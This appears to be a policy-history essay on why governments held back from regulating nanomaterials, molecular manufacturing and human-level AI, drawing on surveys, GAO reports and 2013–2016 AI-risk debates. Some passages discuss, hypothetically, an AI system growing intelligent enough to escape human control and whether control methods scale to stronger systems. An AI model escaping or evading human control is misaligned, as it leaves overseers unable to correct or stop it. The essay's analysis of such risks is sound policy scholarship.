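No government adopted any of these three options for molecular manufacturing between 2010 and 2014, mainly because regulators had nothing to examine. An agency that needed evidence of risk before it could act would have had none. In its 2006 review, the National Research Council had treated the case for the technology as a theoretical analysis of machines that nobody could yet build and whose performance nobody could reliably predict. It recommended funding researchers who could support the theory with experiments.

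Reynolds's preferred model also depended on public money. The rules on genetic engineering had worked partly because the National Institutes of Health funded so much of the research. Very little federal money went to molecular manufacturing, so conditions on grants would have applied to hardly anyone. The Foresight Institute, a group that promoted the technology, had published safety guidelines by 2000, but they were voluntary.

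Waiting was defensible, since molecular manufacturing still does not exist in 2026 in the form its proponents described. Checking every few years whether that was changing would have cost little, but Congress asked for the relevant study only once. No country appears to have passed a law specifically on it since.

### A small field with little money

A small group of researchers took human-level AI much more seriously than governments did. Several worked at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. In 2013 GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, interviewed Carl Shulman, a research associate at the Oxford institute.

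GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013) reports that the Oxford institute had an annual budget of $1.1 million and the equivalent of 12 full-time staff. The budget was about a thousandth of what the US government spent on AI research two years later, and AI was only one of the institute's subjects. A new centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge had one employee, whom it shared with Oxford.

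Shulman thought AI posed a greater risk of human extinction than nuclear war, because survivors of a nuclear war could recover as its effects faded, while a dangerous AI might become more capable over time. He was cautious about lobbying governments because the value of doing so depended on the problem. Campaigners had succeeded with asteroids, where governments only had to spend more on methods that already worked, and a bad policy would not make an asteroid impact more likely. With nuclear weapons, governments were already spending billions, and some policies could backfire.

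AI had the disadvantages of both cases. Governments gave little attention to its dangers, and there was no proven safety method for them to fund. A bad policy could have made things worse, for instance by convincing rival countries that they were in a race. Shulman mentioned the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who thought governments should do no more than fund research on the risk until the technology was closer or better understood.

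One government project that looked useful was a tournament run by the intelligence agencies' research arm to find people who could forecast political events accurately. One team was trying to apply the method to technology. GiveWell also noted that Jason Matheny, a former scholar at the Oxford institute, was now a programme manager at the same agency. So the field had some contact with the government, but through individuals rather than any office responsible for AI risk.

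### Would governments handle AI well?

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, put the question to readers of the online forum LessWrong in 2013. *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* sets out an optimistic argument, whose basic structure came from Shulman:

1. Visible signs will probably appear before human-level AI does, because performance in areas such as vision and speech has mostly improved smoothly.
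2. If political and business leaders see these signs, they will probably take safety measures, as they did with asteroids. An AI disaster would harm them too, so self-interest should help.
3. If they take safety measures, things will go well. Leaders can find good experts, and early AI systems can help to make later ones safe.

Muehlhauser presented the argument to test it and did not accept it. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would arrive without visible signs. He also thought that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that their safety measures would probably be inadequate. The argument also depends on all three of its steps holding. If each step has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all three hold is only about 51%.

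In *Elites and AI*, a follow-up that June, Muehlhauser answered his own question with "probably not" and collected other people's opinions. These show where people disagreed, though he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample.

The economist James Miller feared that countries might race to build superhuman AI. Two countries might both want to develop it slowly and safely, but each would be tempted to hurry in case the other finished first. The invented figures below show how this could happen.

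| What the countries do | Chance of disaster | Chance that A wins | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| A hurries, B goes slowly | 25% | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Both hurry | 40% | 30% | 30% |

If each country cares only about winning, both will hurry. Hurrying raises A's chance of winning from 45% to 67.5% if B goes slowly, and from 7.5% to 30% if B hurries. B faces the same choice. Each country therefore ends up with a 30% chance of winning, instead of the 45% it would have had if both had gone slowly, and the risk of disaster is much higher.

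The result changes if the countries fear disaster enough. Hurrying always adds 22.5 percentage points to a country's chance of winning and 15 points to the risk of disaster. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −*d*, hurrying is worthwhile only when 0.225 is greater than 0.15*d*, that is, when *d* is less than 1.5. A government that thought disaster was twice as bad as winning was good would go slowly even if its rival hurried.

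Some of the optimists were in effect arguing that *d* was large. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, pointed out that nobody profits if AI kills everyone, which gives rivals a reason to work together. The economist Robin Hanson thought Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, but Muehlhauser found no explanation for this view in Hanson's short reply. Miller also worried that companies' investors might ignore the chance that AI destroys the world, because their money would then be worthless whatever they had done with it.

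Another dispute was about whether people would learn to control AI as it improved. Paul Christiano, one of the optimists, expected developers to face a series of gradually harder control problems, with strong commercial reasons to solve each one. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, thought that even after steady progress, some system would eventually become intelligent enough to escape control, and that leaders might then try to slow development, but too late. The disagreement depends largely on whether methods that control a weaker system still work on a much stronger one, which nobody could test in 2013.

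The forum also debated what the US government could do. *AI Policy?*, posted after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, doubted that a company could hide a major AI project from a determined government. If officials thought the project was dangerous, they could probably shut it down on national security grounds, but big companies might lobby against this or move their work abroad.

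Other users replied that AI research needed only an ordinary computer and an internet connection, so governments could not prevent people from doing it in secret. One pointed out that the United States could not even stop Chinese military hackers from attacking American targets. The original author answered that some software needs large teams, and that secrets become harder to keep as more people know them. The author has turned out to be largely right, because the most advanced AI now depends on enormous data centres and large staffs, which are hard to hide.

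### Proposals for regulating AI research, and the objections

Sotala and Yampolskiy brought many of these ideas together in a survey published online in December 2014. They called AI at or above the human level "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Several of the proposals they reviewed gave governments a role:

- Review boards: universities would examine possible AGI research much as they examine medical studies. A board could require supervision, limit funding or forbid a project.
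- A federal board for catastrophic risks: Posner suggested a law requiring reviews of research in dangerous fields, with a ban on projects that created an undue risk to human survival.
- A treaty: the legal scholar Grant Wilson proposed an international body of experts. If they found a "reasonable level of concern" about some research, countries would have to regulate it or temporarily prohibit it.
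- Public funding for safety: John McGinnis, another legal scholar, thought governments should pay for research on safe AGI instead of regulating the field.
- Surveillance: Shulman suggested that early AI systems could help countries check that others were obeying a treaty. They might inspect secret sites and report only violations.

University review boards would not have covered a company like DeepMind. Posner's board might have covered private work, but Congress would have had to give it that power. Wilson's treaty would have had the widest reach but also required the most agreement. McGinnis's plan would have been the easiest to carry out because it required only money, but it would not have stopped a careless developer.

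The objections to regulating AGI resembled those Reynolds had raised about molecular manufacturing. There was no clear line between ordinary AI and AGI, so a regulator would struggle to say which projects the rules covered. Developers could hide AI research more easily than a nuclear weapons programme. A single uncooperative country might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and limits in one country might encourage others to go faster.

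Sotala and Yampolskiy also described political difficulties. Researchers who thought the danger was exaggerated might follow the letter of the rules but ignore their purpose. Companies with money at stake would lobby. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a co-author suggested that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement as startling as the first Soviet satellite. By then, countries might not have time to negotiate a treaty before human-level AI arrived.

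Sotala and Yampolskiy still favoured regulation, though they were unsure what kind would work best. They argued that countries had successfully regulated many technologies, and that an arms race would be among the worst possible outcomes. They also doubted that secrecy would be easy, because advanced research usually needs large investments that others might detect. But they did not expect governments to regulate AGI research soon, since most academics did not consider it a serious threat. Rules on particular uses, such as high-speed trading, would probably not extend to basic research.

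The practical objections were strong against a detailed ban, but much weaker against a duty to report large projects. Officials would only have had to set a threshold of money, staff or computing power, not decide which projects were dangerous. The reports would also have given them the information they needed to carry out any of the stricter proposals.

### The White House looks at AI in 2016

The White House's subcommittee on machine learning and AI began in May 2016. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Science Foundation and seven offices within the Executive Office of the President. Its job was to follow progress in AI, watch for important milestones, share good practice and advise on research priorities, but it had no power to regulate.

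That summer officials held five public workshops, including one on safety and control, and asked for written comments. Felten and Lyons (2016), two of the White House officials who led the work, report 161 responses from researchers, companies, non-profit organisations and individuals.

The National Science and Technology Council published the subcommittee's report in October. It is best known for the view that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be "inadvisable at this time". Officials presented this as the general consensus of commenters, not as their own finding. The commenters were self-selected, and some worked for companies that regulation would affect, so their agreement is weak evidence that such regulation was unwise.

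The officials' own advice was similar, however. They recommended starting with existing rules for products such as cars and aircraft and adapting them where AI changed the risks. If a new rule would raise costs or slow useful innovation, they said, regulators should look for ways to reduce the burden without making people less safe. The White House had taken much the same approach to nanotechnology in 2011. This approach worked only where there was a product and a regulator responsible for it, and neither yet existed for human-level AI.

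The subcommittee discussed how the government might tell that human-level AI was approaching. Researchers suggested three kinds of milestone. The first was a single system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that could do all the housework a person does. The second was a single method that could replace several others, each suited to a different problem. The third was a system that could apply a skill it had learned to other tasks, such as a program trained to translate English into Spanish that could quickly learn to write poetry in Russian. Large language models have since achieved much of the second and third.

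The council wanted the subcommittee to report regularly on such milestones to senior officials, and wanted the government to monitor AI abroad. It also recommended that companies tell the government about their general progress, including whether they expected to reach a milestone soon. That recommendation came closest to filling the gap that Google's purchase of DeepMind had shown, but the reporting would be voluntary. Officials noted that commercial laboratories regularly published their findings, but warned that competition might make them more secretive.

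Officials knew how unreliable technology forecasts were. One review had found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. In a survey of AI researchers, half thought there was at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Officials nevertheless called it very unlikely within 20 years, which made voluntary monitoring look sufficient.

### The position in late 2026

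Governments now have laws on AI and openly discuss losing control of it, but many of the rules are unfinished. The European Union's AI Act covers AI in general. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called on countries to agree that humans must always stay in control. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement that includes independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Such an agreement would go well beyond the voluntary updates of 2016,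 but so far it is only proposed.

Outsiders can also learn more about a private laboratory than they could about DeepMind in 2014. In November 2026 METR, an independent AI evaluator, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But METR is not a regulator and cannot order a company to stop. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers speed up.

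## Whether officials thought regulation was feasible

In 2010 the American officials who worked on nanomaterials thought, on average, that government agencies were not ready to control the risks, but as a group they still wanted more regulation. Senior officials in Washington gave reasons for holding back, some about what regulators were able to do and others about whether new rules were necessary or welcome.

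### A survey of 254 experts

The best evidence on what officials thought comes from a web survey that ran from 2 June to 8 November 2010. *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness for Managing the Risks of Nanotechnologies* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2013) reports the answers of 254 experts living in the United States: 114 nanoscientists and engineers, 86 scientists who studied the safety of nanomaterials, and 54 regulators. The researchers looked for regulators at federal research institutes and state agencies as well as at EPA and FDA.

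The researchers listed 14 situations involving nanotechnology, such as medical devices and industrial workplaces. For each one, they asked how strongly people agreed that US agencies were "adequately prepared" to control the risks, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). In 10 of the 14 situations, all three groups averaged below the midpoint. A group leaned towards agreement only once, when the nanoscientists rated computers and electronic devices. The regulators gave the lowest average every time, usually below 2, the score for "disagree".

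The researchers combined each person's ratings into a single preparedness score. The nanoscientists averaged 0.21, the safety scientists 0.02 and the regulators −0.47. The scores are scaled so that the average for all respondents is zero and one unit is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. The nanoscientists were therefore slightly less pessimistic than the average respondent, but they may still have thought the agencies were unprepared.

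The regulators scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation below the nanoscientists. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen regulator would be less confident than a randomly chosen nanoscientist about 69% of the time. The groups clearly differed, but many regulators must have been more confident than many of the scientists.

### What 54 regulators can show

The researchers invited 2,100 people in the United States and Canada and analysed 404 replies. They put the response rate at 16% for nanoscientists, 33% for safety scientists and 32% for regulators, and attributed the low rate among nanoscientists to outdated addresses. Ninety-five people did not say where they lived, so they are missing from the American results, and the researchers could not calculate separate response rates for Americans.

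Chance alone is unlikely to explain the regulators' low score, since the margin of error for 54 people is only about 0.27 either way. But that calculation assumes that the people who replied resembled those who did not. Suppose regulators were evenly split on whether agencies were prepared, and 44% of the doubters replied but only 20% of the others. The response rate would be 32%, as in the survey, and doubters would make up 69% of the replies. The survey probably also missed officials with little interest in nanotechnology, because the researchers found regulators through conference lists, referrals and agency websites.

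The survey is therefore good evidence that many officials close to the subject had serious doubts, but it does not show how common those doubts were among regulators generally. It also does not show that the agencies were unprepared or that regulation was infeasible, since an official might have answered "strongly disagree" only because an agency needed more toxicologists.

Barbara Herr Harthorn, one of the researchers, said that "the people responsible for regulation are the most skeptical about their ability to regulate", as quoted in PCI Magazine's *Survey Reveals Regulatory Agencies Viewed as Unprepared for Nanotechnology Risks*. Her statement goes a little further than the survey question, which asked about US agencies in general, not the respondent's own. In the paper, the researchers were more cautious and thought that regulators might be the best judges of the matter but might also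 focus too narrowly on risk.

### Why the regulators were less confident

People who saw the risks of nanomaterials as new and uncertain had the least confidence in the agencies. With other factors held constant, people one standard deviation higher on this measure rated the agencies' preparedness 0.40 standard deviations lower. Confidence was higher among people who trusted the agencies more (by 0.21) and among those with more conservative views (by 0.15). It was lower (by 0.14) among people who wanted many groups, including companies and consumers, to share responsibility for managing the risks. The full model, which also included factors such as age and education, explained about a third of the variation.

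Once the researchers had controlled for these views, being a regulator made no statistically significant difference. Trust does not explain the gap between the groups, because all three trusted the agencies about equally. Regulators seem to have been less confident largely because they saw the risks as newer. This finding is partly circular, because one of the statements used to measure novelty was that existing methods of risk assessment were unsuitable for nanomaterials. Anyone who agrees with that already partly believes that regulators are unprepared.

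*Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014), a companion study, used all 404 replies to compare opinions of the risks themselves. Sixty-one percent of nanoscientists thought the benefits of nanotechnology would greatly outweigh its risks, compared with 44% of safety scientists and 28% of regulators. Regulators were also the most likely to say that they did not know (23%, against 11% of nanoscientists). The three groups gave similar ratings to the risks of ten other technologies, including nuclear power, pesticides and vaccines, so the regulators' views on nanotechnology did not simply reflect greater anxiety in general.

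All three groups thought that existing rules were insufficient. On average they preferred precaution to voluntary or market-based approaches, and regulators had the strongest preference. The precautionary measures in the survey ranged from better product information to delaying commercial development until researchers had studied how to control the risks. The EPA's voluntary programme had ended six months before the survey began, and Beaudrie and colleagues suggest that regulators doubted such schemes because they had first-hand experience of them.

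The low preparedness scores are therefore a poor argument against regulating. That same autumn, EPA sent the White House two draft rules on nanomaterials, which it probably would not have done if it had thought such rules were unworkable.

### Five reasons for holding back

Officials who argued for restraint were making different claims: that regulation was not feasible, that it was not yet needed, or that it was not desirable. Better methods or more staff would be a reason to reconsider the first claim, and evidence of harm would be a reason to reconsider the second, but neither would necessarily persuade an official who did not want regulation.

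| Reason | An official example | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|
| The technology was too unsettled | NHTSA said in 2013 that detailed rules for self-driving cars were not "feasible at this time" | Not feasible |
| Test methods and definitions were missing | Michael Fitzpatrick of OIRA said in 2011 that science needs time to catch up with a new technology | Not feasible |
| Existing law was enough | Stephen Owens of EPA objected in 2011 to a draft report title saying that the agency could not effectively manage nanomaterial risks | Not needed |
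| Rules would cost jobs and trade | President Obama's January 2011 order on regulation called for protecting the public while promoting competitiveness and job creation | Not wanted |
| The power lay with someone else | Fitzpatrick said that the White House's reliance on existing regulations reflected deference to Congress | Not feasible for that office |

NHTSA had a sound case against setting detailed standards while the technology was unsettled, but that case did not apply to collecting information, which NHTSA advised states to do in the same document.

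Experience in Britain supports the same conclusion. David Willetts, the science minister from 2010 to 2014, first proposed in 2013 that Britain develop the ability to launch spacecraft. Parliament passed a framework law in 2018. In *Regulation and innovation*, Willetts (2026) credits that law with giving Britain an advantage in the race for a European launch site, but considers some of the detailed regulations that followed defective. He takes this as a warning against "getting too prescriptive too early".

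Willetts is not a neutral witness. As minister he secured £600 million for fields that included synthetic biology and autonomous systems, according to David Willetts' *Lord Willetts appointed as Chair of the Regulatory Innovation Office*. He now chairs the Regulatory Innovation Office, whose job is to remove regulatory barriers to new technology. He also co-chairs a firm that invests in synthetic biology companies, which he declared to the House of Lords in April 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Engineering Biology (Science and Technology Committee Report) Debate* (2025). But his point about space launch is more credible because the rules he criticises were made under governments of his own party.

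The lack of test methods was a real obstacle, and the regulators in the survey plainly felt it, but it did not prevent all action, as EPA's 2008 orders on carbon nanotubes showed. Beaudrie's 2013 doctoral thesis, *From cradle-to-grave at the nanoscale*, recommends tools for such cases, including "control banding", which means sorting materials into a few broad groups by likely danger and applying standard precautions to each. This will be too strict for some materials and too lax for others, but it doesn't require waiting for a full set of toxicity tests. The lack of definitions was a weaker excuse, since the European Commission adopted one in 2011 despite the scientific uncertainty.

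Owens was largely right about EPA's powers, as the agency's own inspectors agreed, but those powers did not guarantee complete coverage. Beaudrie traced nanomaterials through their life cycle under federal law and found "myriad gaps" through which they might escape oversight altogether. The thesis and the survey are partly the same person's work, so they are not independent evidence, but GAO had found similar gaps in 2010.

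The worry about jobs and trade is hard to test because officials rarely put a figure on it. EPA did estimate the cost of its nanomaterial reporting rule. Its first and highest estimate, $3.1 million a year, was only about 0.2% of the roughly $1.4 billion that Congress had been spending on nanotechnology research in an average year. White House officials were more concerned about stigma, which might have cost companies far more if it had scared off foreign buyers, but nobody seems to have measured it.

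Evidence about regulation in general is also inconclusive. Willetts cites an estimate that the accumulated cost of all regulation slowed American growth by 0.8 percentage points a year from 1997 to 2012. He also cites a review for the British government which found that rules on product markets did the most damage, by keeping new companies out, while environmental rules could encourage innovation. A duty to report nanomaterials is closer to an environmental rule, though a costly approval process could well keep small companies out.

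Fitzpatrick had a point about Congress, since only Congress could amend TSCA. But EPA could already require reports, so deference to Congress cannot explain why Fitzpatrick's office held up the reporting rule.

A similar problem arises when power is split among several regulators. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority decides whether a drone may fly, and it focuses on the risk of collisions. Falls from height killed 50 British workers in 2023–24, some of them doing jobs a drone could do, such as inspecting tall structures. But a different regulator is responsible for preventing those deaths. Willetts wants ministers to weigh such risks and benefits together and send regulators written instructions, which would also protect the regulators if something went wrong. He uses the example to argue for looser rules, but split responsibility can just as easily mean that no regulator deals with a danger.

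Officials often mixed these reasons. The White House memoranda of 2011 cited both limited evidence and concerns about trade, so a reader could not tell whether better evidence would change the policy. The bioethics commission was clearer, concluding only that synthetic biology did not need new rules yet.

### What British officials told campaigners

Over about a year ending in 2014, members of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a British group that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, met privately with politicians, advisers and civil servants more than a dozen times. They had drawn up hundreds of policy ideas on technology, poverty and animal welfare. By the group's account, policymakers found many of the ideas interesting but dropped most of them without further study.

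When officials considered an idea infeasible, the reason was usually political. The idea would cost the government money, cost some voters money even if it saved others more, or use up goodwill that a minister needed for something else. Some ideas, such as more shelters against global disasters, seemed too odd. "Not feasible" in this sense is close to "not wanted" and has little to do with whether a policy would work.

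Two proposals on dangerous technologies got further. The first was an international panel to summarise what scientists knew about the risks of biotechnology, modelled on the United Nations panel on climate change. Steve Stedman, a former UN assistant secretary-general, had already explored the idea with more than 50 experts. He found no senior figure willing to champion it and little confidence that it would succeed, and he returned his remaining funding. Experts still disagreed about whether some dangerous experiments should go ahead, so a panel would have had no consensus to report. Biologists also had less reason than climate scientists to warn about risks, because doing so might lead to restrictions on their own work, whereas climate scientists' warnings had brought their field more research money.

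The campaigners' other proposal was a parliamentary inquiry into unprecedented technological risks, which would have required the government to reply in writing. But parliamentary committees depend on what witnesses tell them, and there was so little research on possible policies that witnesses would have had few to recommend.

The campaigners had expected to spend their time persuading people that there was a problem. Policymakers accepted this more readily than expected and moved on to what should be done, where the campaigners had least to offer. Policymakers also assumed that the campaigners would work out the answers. This does not fit any of the five reasons in the table. No one in government took on the job of designing regulation, although there were no claims that it was impossible or unnecessary.

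This account comes only from the campaigners, and it doesn't name the policymakers. Most of the ideas the policymakers rejected had nothing to do with technology. Still, the campaigners had little motive to invent an account that showed how unprepared they had been.

Several of them, including Niel Bowerman, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, helped to write the Future of Humanity Institute's policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014). It appeared that September and was apparently the report that the group circulated in several government departments. It cited a 2012 survey in which leading AI researchers saw a 10% chance that AI would be able to do most human jobs within two decades.

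Two months later the government's chief scientific adviser published his first annual report, *Innovation: Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It* (Walport and Craig, 2014). In one chapter of the accompanying evidence, *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) urged policymakers to take account of unlikely events that could end humanity. The government published the argument but noted that contributors' views were not official policy.

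Willetts recalls that British officials in these years also tended to assume that technology would not change during the life of a policy. As science minister, he tried and failed to get a review of policy on disabled people to consider advances in assistive technology. The officials' assumption may have mattered as much as any stated objection, because those who made it would not have asked whether regulating a future technology was feasible. Willetts thinks this habit has since faded. In 2026 he still favours regulating the uses of a technology rather than the technology as a whole, which was also the usual approach in the early 2010s.

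### Did waiting produce the missing knowledge?

The best argument for waiting is that governments are slow to correct a bad rule. Willetts gives the example of a 2001 European directive on clinical trials, which required strict approvals to protect patients. The paperwork discouraged flexible trials, in which doctors can stop an unsafe treatment early or expand a successful one, so some patients stayed longer on drugs that did not work. The European Union agreed a replacement in 2014, but it did not take effect until 2022. Waiting for better evidence might have spared patients two decades of a rule that sometimes harmed them.

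Waiting can also show that a rule is unnecessary. In 2021 a British expert council concluded that nuclear fusion was inherently safer than fission and needed very different rules, and ministers kept fusion out of the rules for nuclear power stations. Molecular manufacturing was never developed, so appointing inspectors for it in 2010 would have been unnecessary.

Critics of waiting reply that some mistakes leave no chance to learn. The Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that Hiroshima was bombed only six years after Einstein's letter warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. If officials react only when a technology is almost ready, they may be too late. The institute also thought governments would tend to wait too long, because regulation has visible costs for a few companies, which will lobby against it, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone, including people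 not yet born.

The institute based its estimate of what was at stake on a world economy of $70 trillion a year. Discounted at 3% a year, all future output is worth more than $2,000 trillion today. If the chance of a technological catastrophe is 10% over a century, or about 0.1% a year, and a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of that value, the expected loss is about $200 billion a year. The 10% figure is the least reliable, since it came from people attending a conference on global risks. If the chance were 1% over a century, the expected loss would still be $20 billion a year.

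Even if the expected loss is large, a particular rule may not reduce it, and the institute admitted that many of the risks were "still too unknown" for policies aimed at a specific outcome. It mainly asked governments to fund research into the dangers, commission an independent review, and give scientists a way to report safety concerns anonymously. Someone who opposed early regulation could have accepted all of these proposals. The strongest argument against waiting therefore only supported learning more about the risks in the meantime, which officials often promised to do.

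Efforts to gather information before regulating had mixed success. The OECD's testing programme improved the methods for studying nanomaterials, but NHTSA's research had not led to a federal standard for driving software by 2025. EPA learned little about existing nanomaterials while its reporting rule was held up in review, so the delay prolonged the lack of knowledge that officials had cited as a reason to wait.

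Between 2019 and 2024, Britain spent £125 million of public money and £175 million from private sources on a programme to develop drones and other new aircraft. Everyone involved knew that regulation was a problem for drones, but the programme did not solve it. Willetts thinks this was partly because companies had to fly in specially controlled areas, so regulators learned little about how drones would cope with ordinary, crowded airspace.

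He prefers the "sandboxes" that Britain's financial regulator introduced in 2016, in which companies test new products on real customers under relaxed rules while the regulator watches. That works for a payment app, where the regulator can limit the losses and compensate the customers, but learning about an engineered virus this way would be reckless.

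## How far oversight lagged behind research

Waiting for better evidence helps only if knowledge of the risks can catch up with the technology. Research on nanomaterial safety was growing quickly before 2010, but from a very small base. Researchers estimated in 2009 that American industry would need 34 to 53 years to test existing nanomaterials thoroughly. AI advanced much faster after 2012, but Congress apparently held no hearing devoted to it until 2016.

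### The pacing problem

Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, made the fullest case in these years that the law was falling behind. They argued that science and technology were speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts were slowing down. Either trend alone would widen the gap, but the two call for different remedies. A government can simplify its own procedures much more easily than it can slow research around the world.

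Marchant cited the exponential growth of computing power, similar gains in reading and making DNA, and the rise in nanotechnology patents as evidence that technology was advancing faster. In one of his examples of rigid law, which concerned smog, Congress tied the requirements for reducing ozone to an existing air-quality standard and made no allowance for the periodic updates that the same law told EPA to make. Applying the old requirements to a new standard would have been absurd. This was a serious mistake, but new technology did not cause it, since Congress had ordered the updates.

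Peter French, whose ethics centre at Arizona State University helped fund the project, warned in the foreword that the lag could grow exponentially until law and ethics became irrelevant. That does not follow from the growth of technology, because a computer chip with twice as many transistors does not need twice as many laws.

In 2010, GAO offered a more precise test: a technology trend had a high "clockspeed" if it moved faster than the trends an agency had dealt with before, grew exponentially, or doubled or tripled within three or four years. The exponential criterion is too broad, because anything that grows by a steady 1% a year grows exponentially. Doubling in four years is a better test, since it requires growth of about 19% a year. GAO warned that agencies unable to keep up might be "in a constant catch-up position".

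David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that society can change a technology easily when it is new, but does not yet know what needs changing. By the time the harm is clear, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This became known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early rules on nanoscale titanium dioxide, for example, would have rested on very little evidence, but by 2010 manufacturers were adding it to sunscreens, paints, cement and windows. The dilemma is worse when a technology spreads quickly, because regulators have less time to learn about its harms before it becomes hard to change. Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that are easy to reverse, so that mistakes matter less.

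### How fast was nanotechnology growing?

GAO's figures allow a rough check of nanotechnology against its own test.

| Measure | Change | Did it at least double in four years? |
|---|---|---|
| US nanotechnology patents issued per year | 125 in 1985 to 4,995 in 2005 | Yes, on average, doubling every 3.8 years |
| Consumer products on the Wilson Center's list | Up 379% from 2006 to 2009 | Yes |
| Publications on safety per year | 128 in 2005 to 721 in 2009 | Yes |
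| Federal nanotechnology research | $1.3 billion in 2006 to $1.9 billion in 2010 | No |
| Federal research on safety, in 2010 dollars | $43.3 million in 2006 to $90.2 million in 2010 | Yes, but only just |

Safety publications grew by about 54% a year, doubling roughly every 19 months. They measure what scientists were learning about the risks. The number of listed products is a better measure of how fast the technology itself was moving, although the list may have grown partly because researchers became better at finding products.

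Scientists published 1,885 safety papers between 2005 and 2009, nearly two for every product on the list, but the research concentrated on a few materials. EPA told GAO that some silica particles and carbon black were among the best studied, while much less was known about nanoscale aluminium oxide and clays. One company was already selling a mixture of nylon and nanoscale clay for beer bottles.

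Market forecasts also implied that nanotechnology was changing rapidly. GAO reported in 2012 that the number of nanotechnology products might double every three years, producing a $3 trillion world market by 2020. A market estimated at $254 billion in 2009 would reach about $3.2 trillion by 2020 if it doubled every three years. But these sums were for goods containing nanotechnology, so they could rise sharply without much new material reaching the public.

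### The money spent on safety

Federal agencies spent about $1.7 billion on nanotechnology research in fiscal year 2009, bringing the total since 2001 to more than $10.5 billion. About 4% of the 2009 money went to research on health, safety and the environment. The share was 3% in 2006, or $37.7 million, according to GAO (2008), and it reached 5% in 2010. The 2009 economic stimulus provided an extra $511 million for nanotechnology, but only $12 million of that, or 2.3%, was for safety.

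The true share spent on safety research was probably a little lower. GAO examined 236 projects that seven agencies had classified as safety research in 2010, and could not establish that 43 of them were mainly about risk. Some of the 43 were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect germs. The National Science Foundation, which funded 20 of them, said it had included projects with some relevance to safety. Excluding the 43 projects, which cost about $15 million, lowers safety's share of the 2010 budget from about 5% to 4%. GAO had found a similar problem in the 2006 figures, where agencies had misclassified 22 of 119 projects.

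Part of the growth also came from changes in reporting, because the figures left out the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission until 2009. Excluding those two agencies, safety spending rose by about 90% after inflation between 2006 and 2010.

A small percentage does not prove that the government spent too little, since some research is much more expensive than safety testing, but officials had not worked out how much they needed. In 2012 GAO recommended that the White House science office estimate the cost of the necessary safety research and set targets for it. In June 2016 an official told GAO that no estimates or targets existed beyond what agencies had already published, and GAO closed both recommendations as not implemented. "If there were more dollars we would move faster," Sally Tinkle, deputy director of the office that coordinated the federal programme, said in the 2011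 article *Engineered Nanoparticles in Consumer Products*.

### How long would testing take?

Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar estimated what it would cost American industry to test existing nanomaterials in *The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation* (2009). They collected information on the size and research spending of 329 firms. According to Nanowerk's *Calculating the costs of testing for nanotechnology risks* (2009), companies did not publish how much they spent on nanomaterials or on studying their hazards, so the researchers assumed different amounts for firms of different sizes. They took the price of each test from data on REACH.

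The total cost of testing nanomaterials depended on how dangerous they were likely to be. If most were safe and needed only simple screening, testing would cost $249 million. If all of them needed long-term animal studies, it would cost $1.18 billion. Assuming mid-range research budgets and plausible spending on hazard testing, the more thorough programme would take 34 to 53 years.

Those figures imply that the whole industry would spend about $22 million to $35 million a year on testing, or roughly $68,000 to $105,000 per firm. At that rate, companies would test only 2% to 3% of the existing materials each year, and the backlog would never clear if they introduced new ones any faster than that.

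The estimate depends heavily on spending, however. If the testing budget grew by 20% a year, as the number of nanotechnology patents had, companies could finish testing the existing materials in about 11 to 13 years. The 53-year figure is best read as a measure of how little industry was likely to spend rather than as a forecast.

The cost could also be much higher. A full set of toxicity tests for a pesticide costs $8 million to $16 million, and testing and assessment together can take eight years or more, according to *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* (2021). At those prices, $1.18 billion would pay for tests on only about 74 to 148 materials, out of the roughly 1,300 on the market implied by EPA's estimate. Most industrial materials would not need such extensive tests, but some would, and more money would do little to shorten studies that follow animals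 for years.

Choi and colleagues recommended testing in tiers, as REACH does, with regulators using existing knowledge of toxicity and exposure to decide which materials needed the most rigorous tests. A less strict approach that still took the risks seriously would cut total costs by about 40%, according to a passage quoted in Technology Law Source's *The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation* (2009). If that saving applies to the $1.18 billion programme, the time needed falls to between 20 and 32 years at the same rate of spending.

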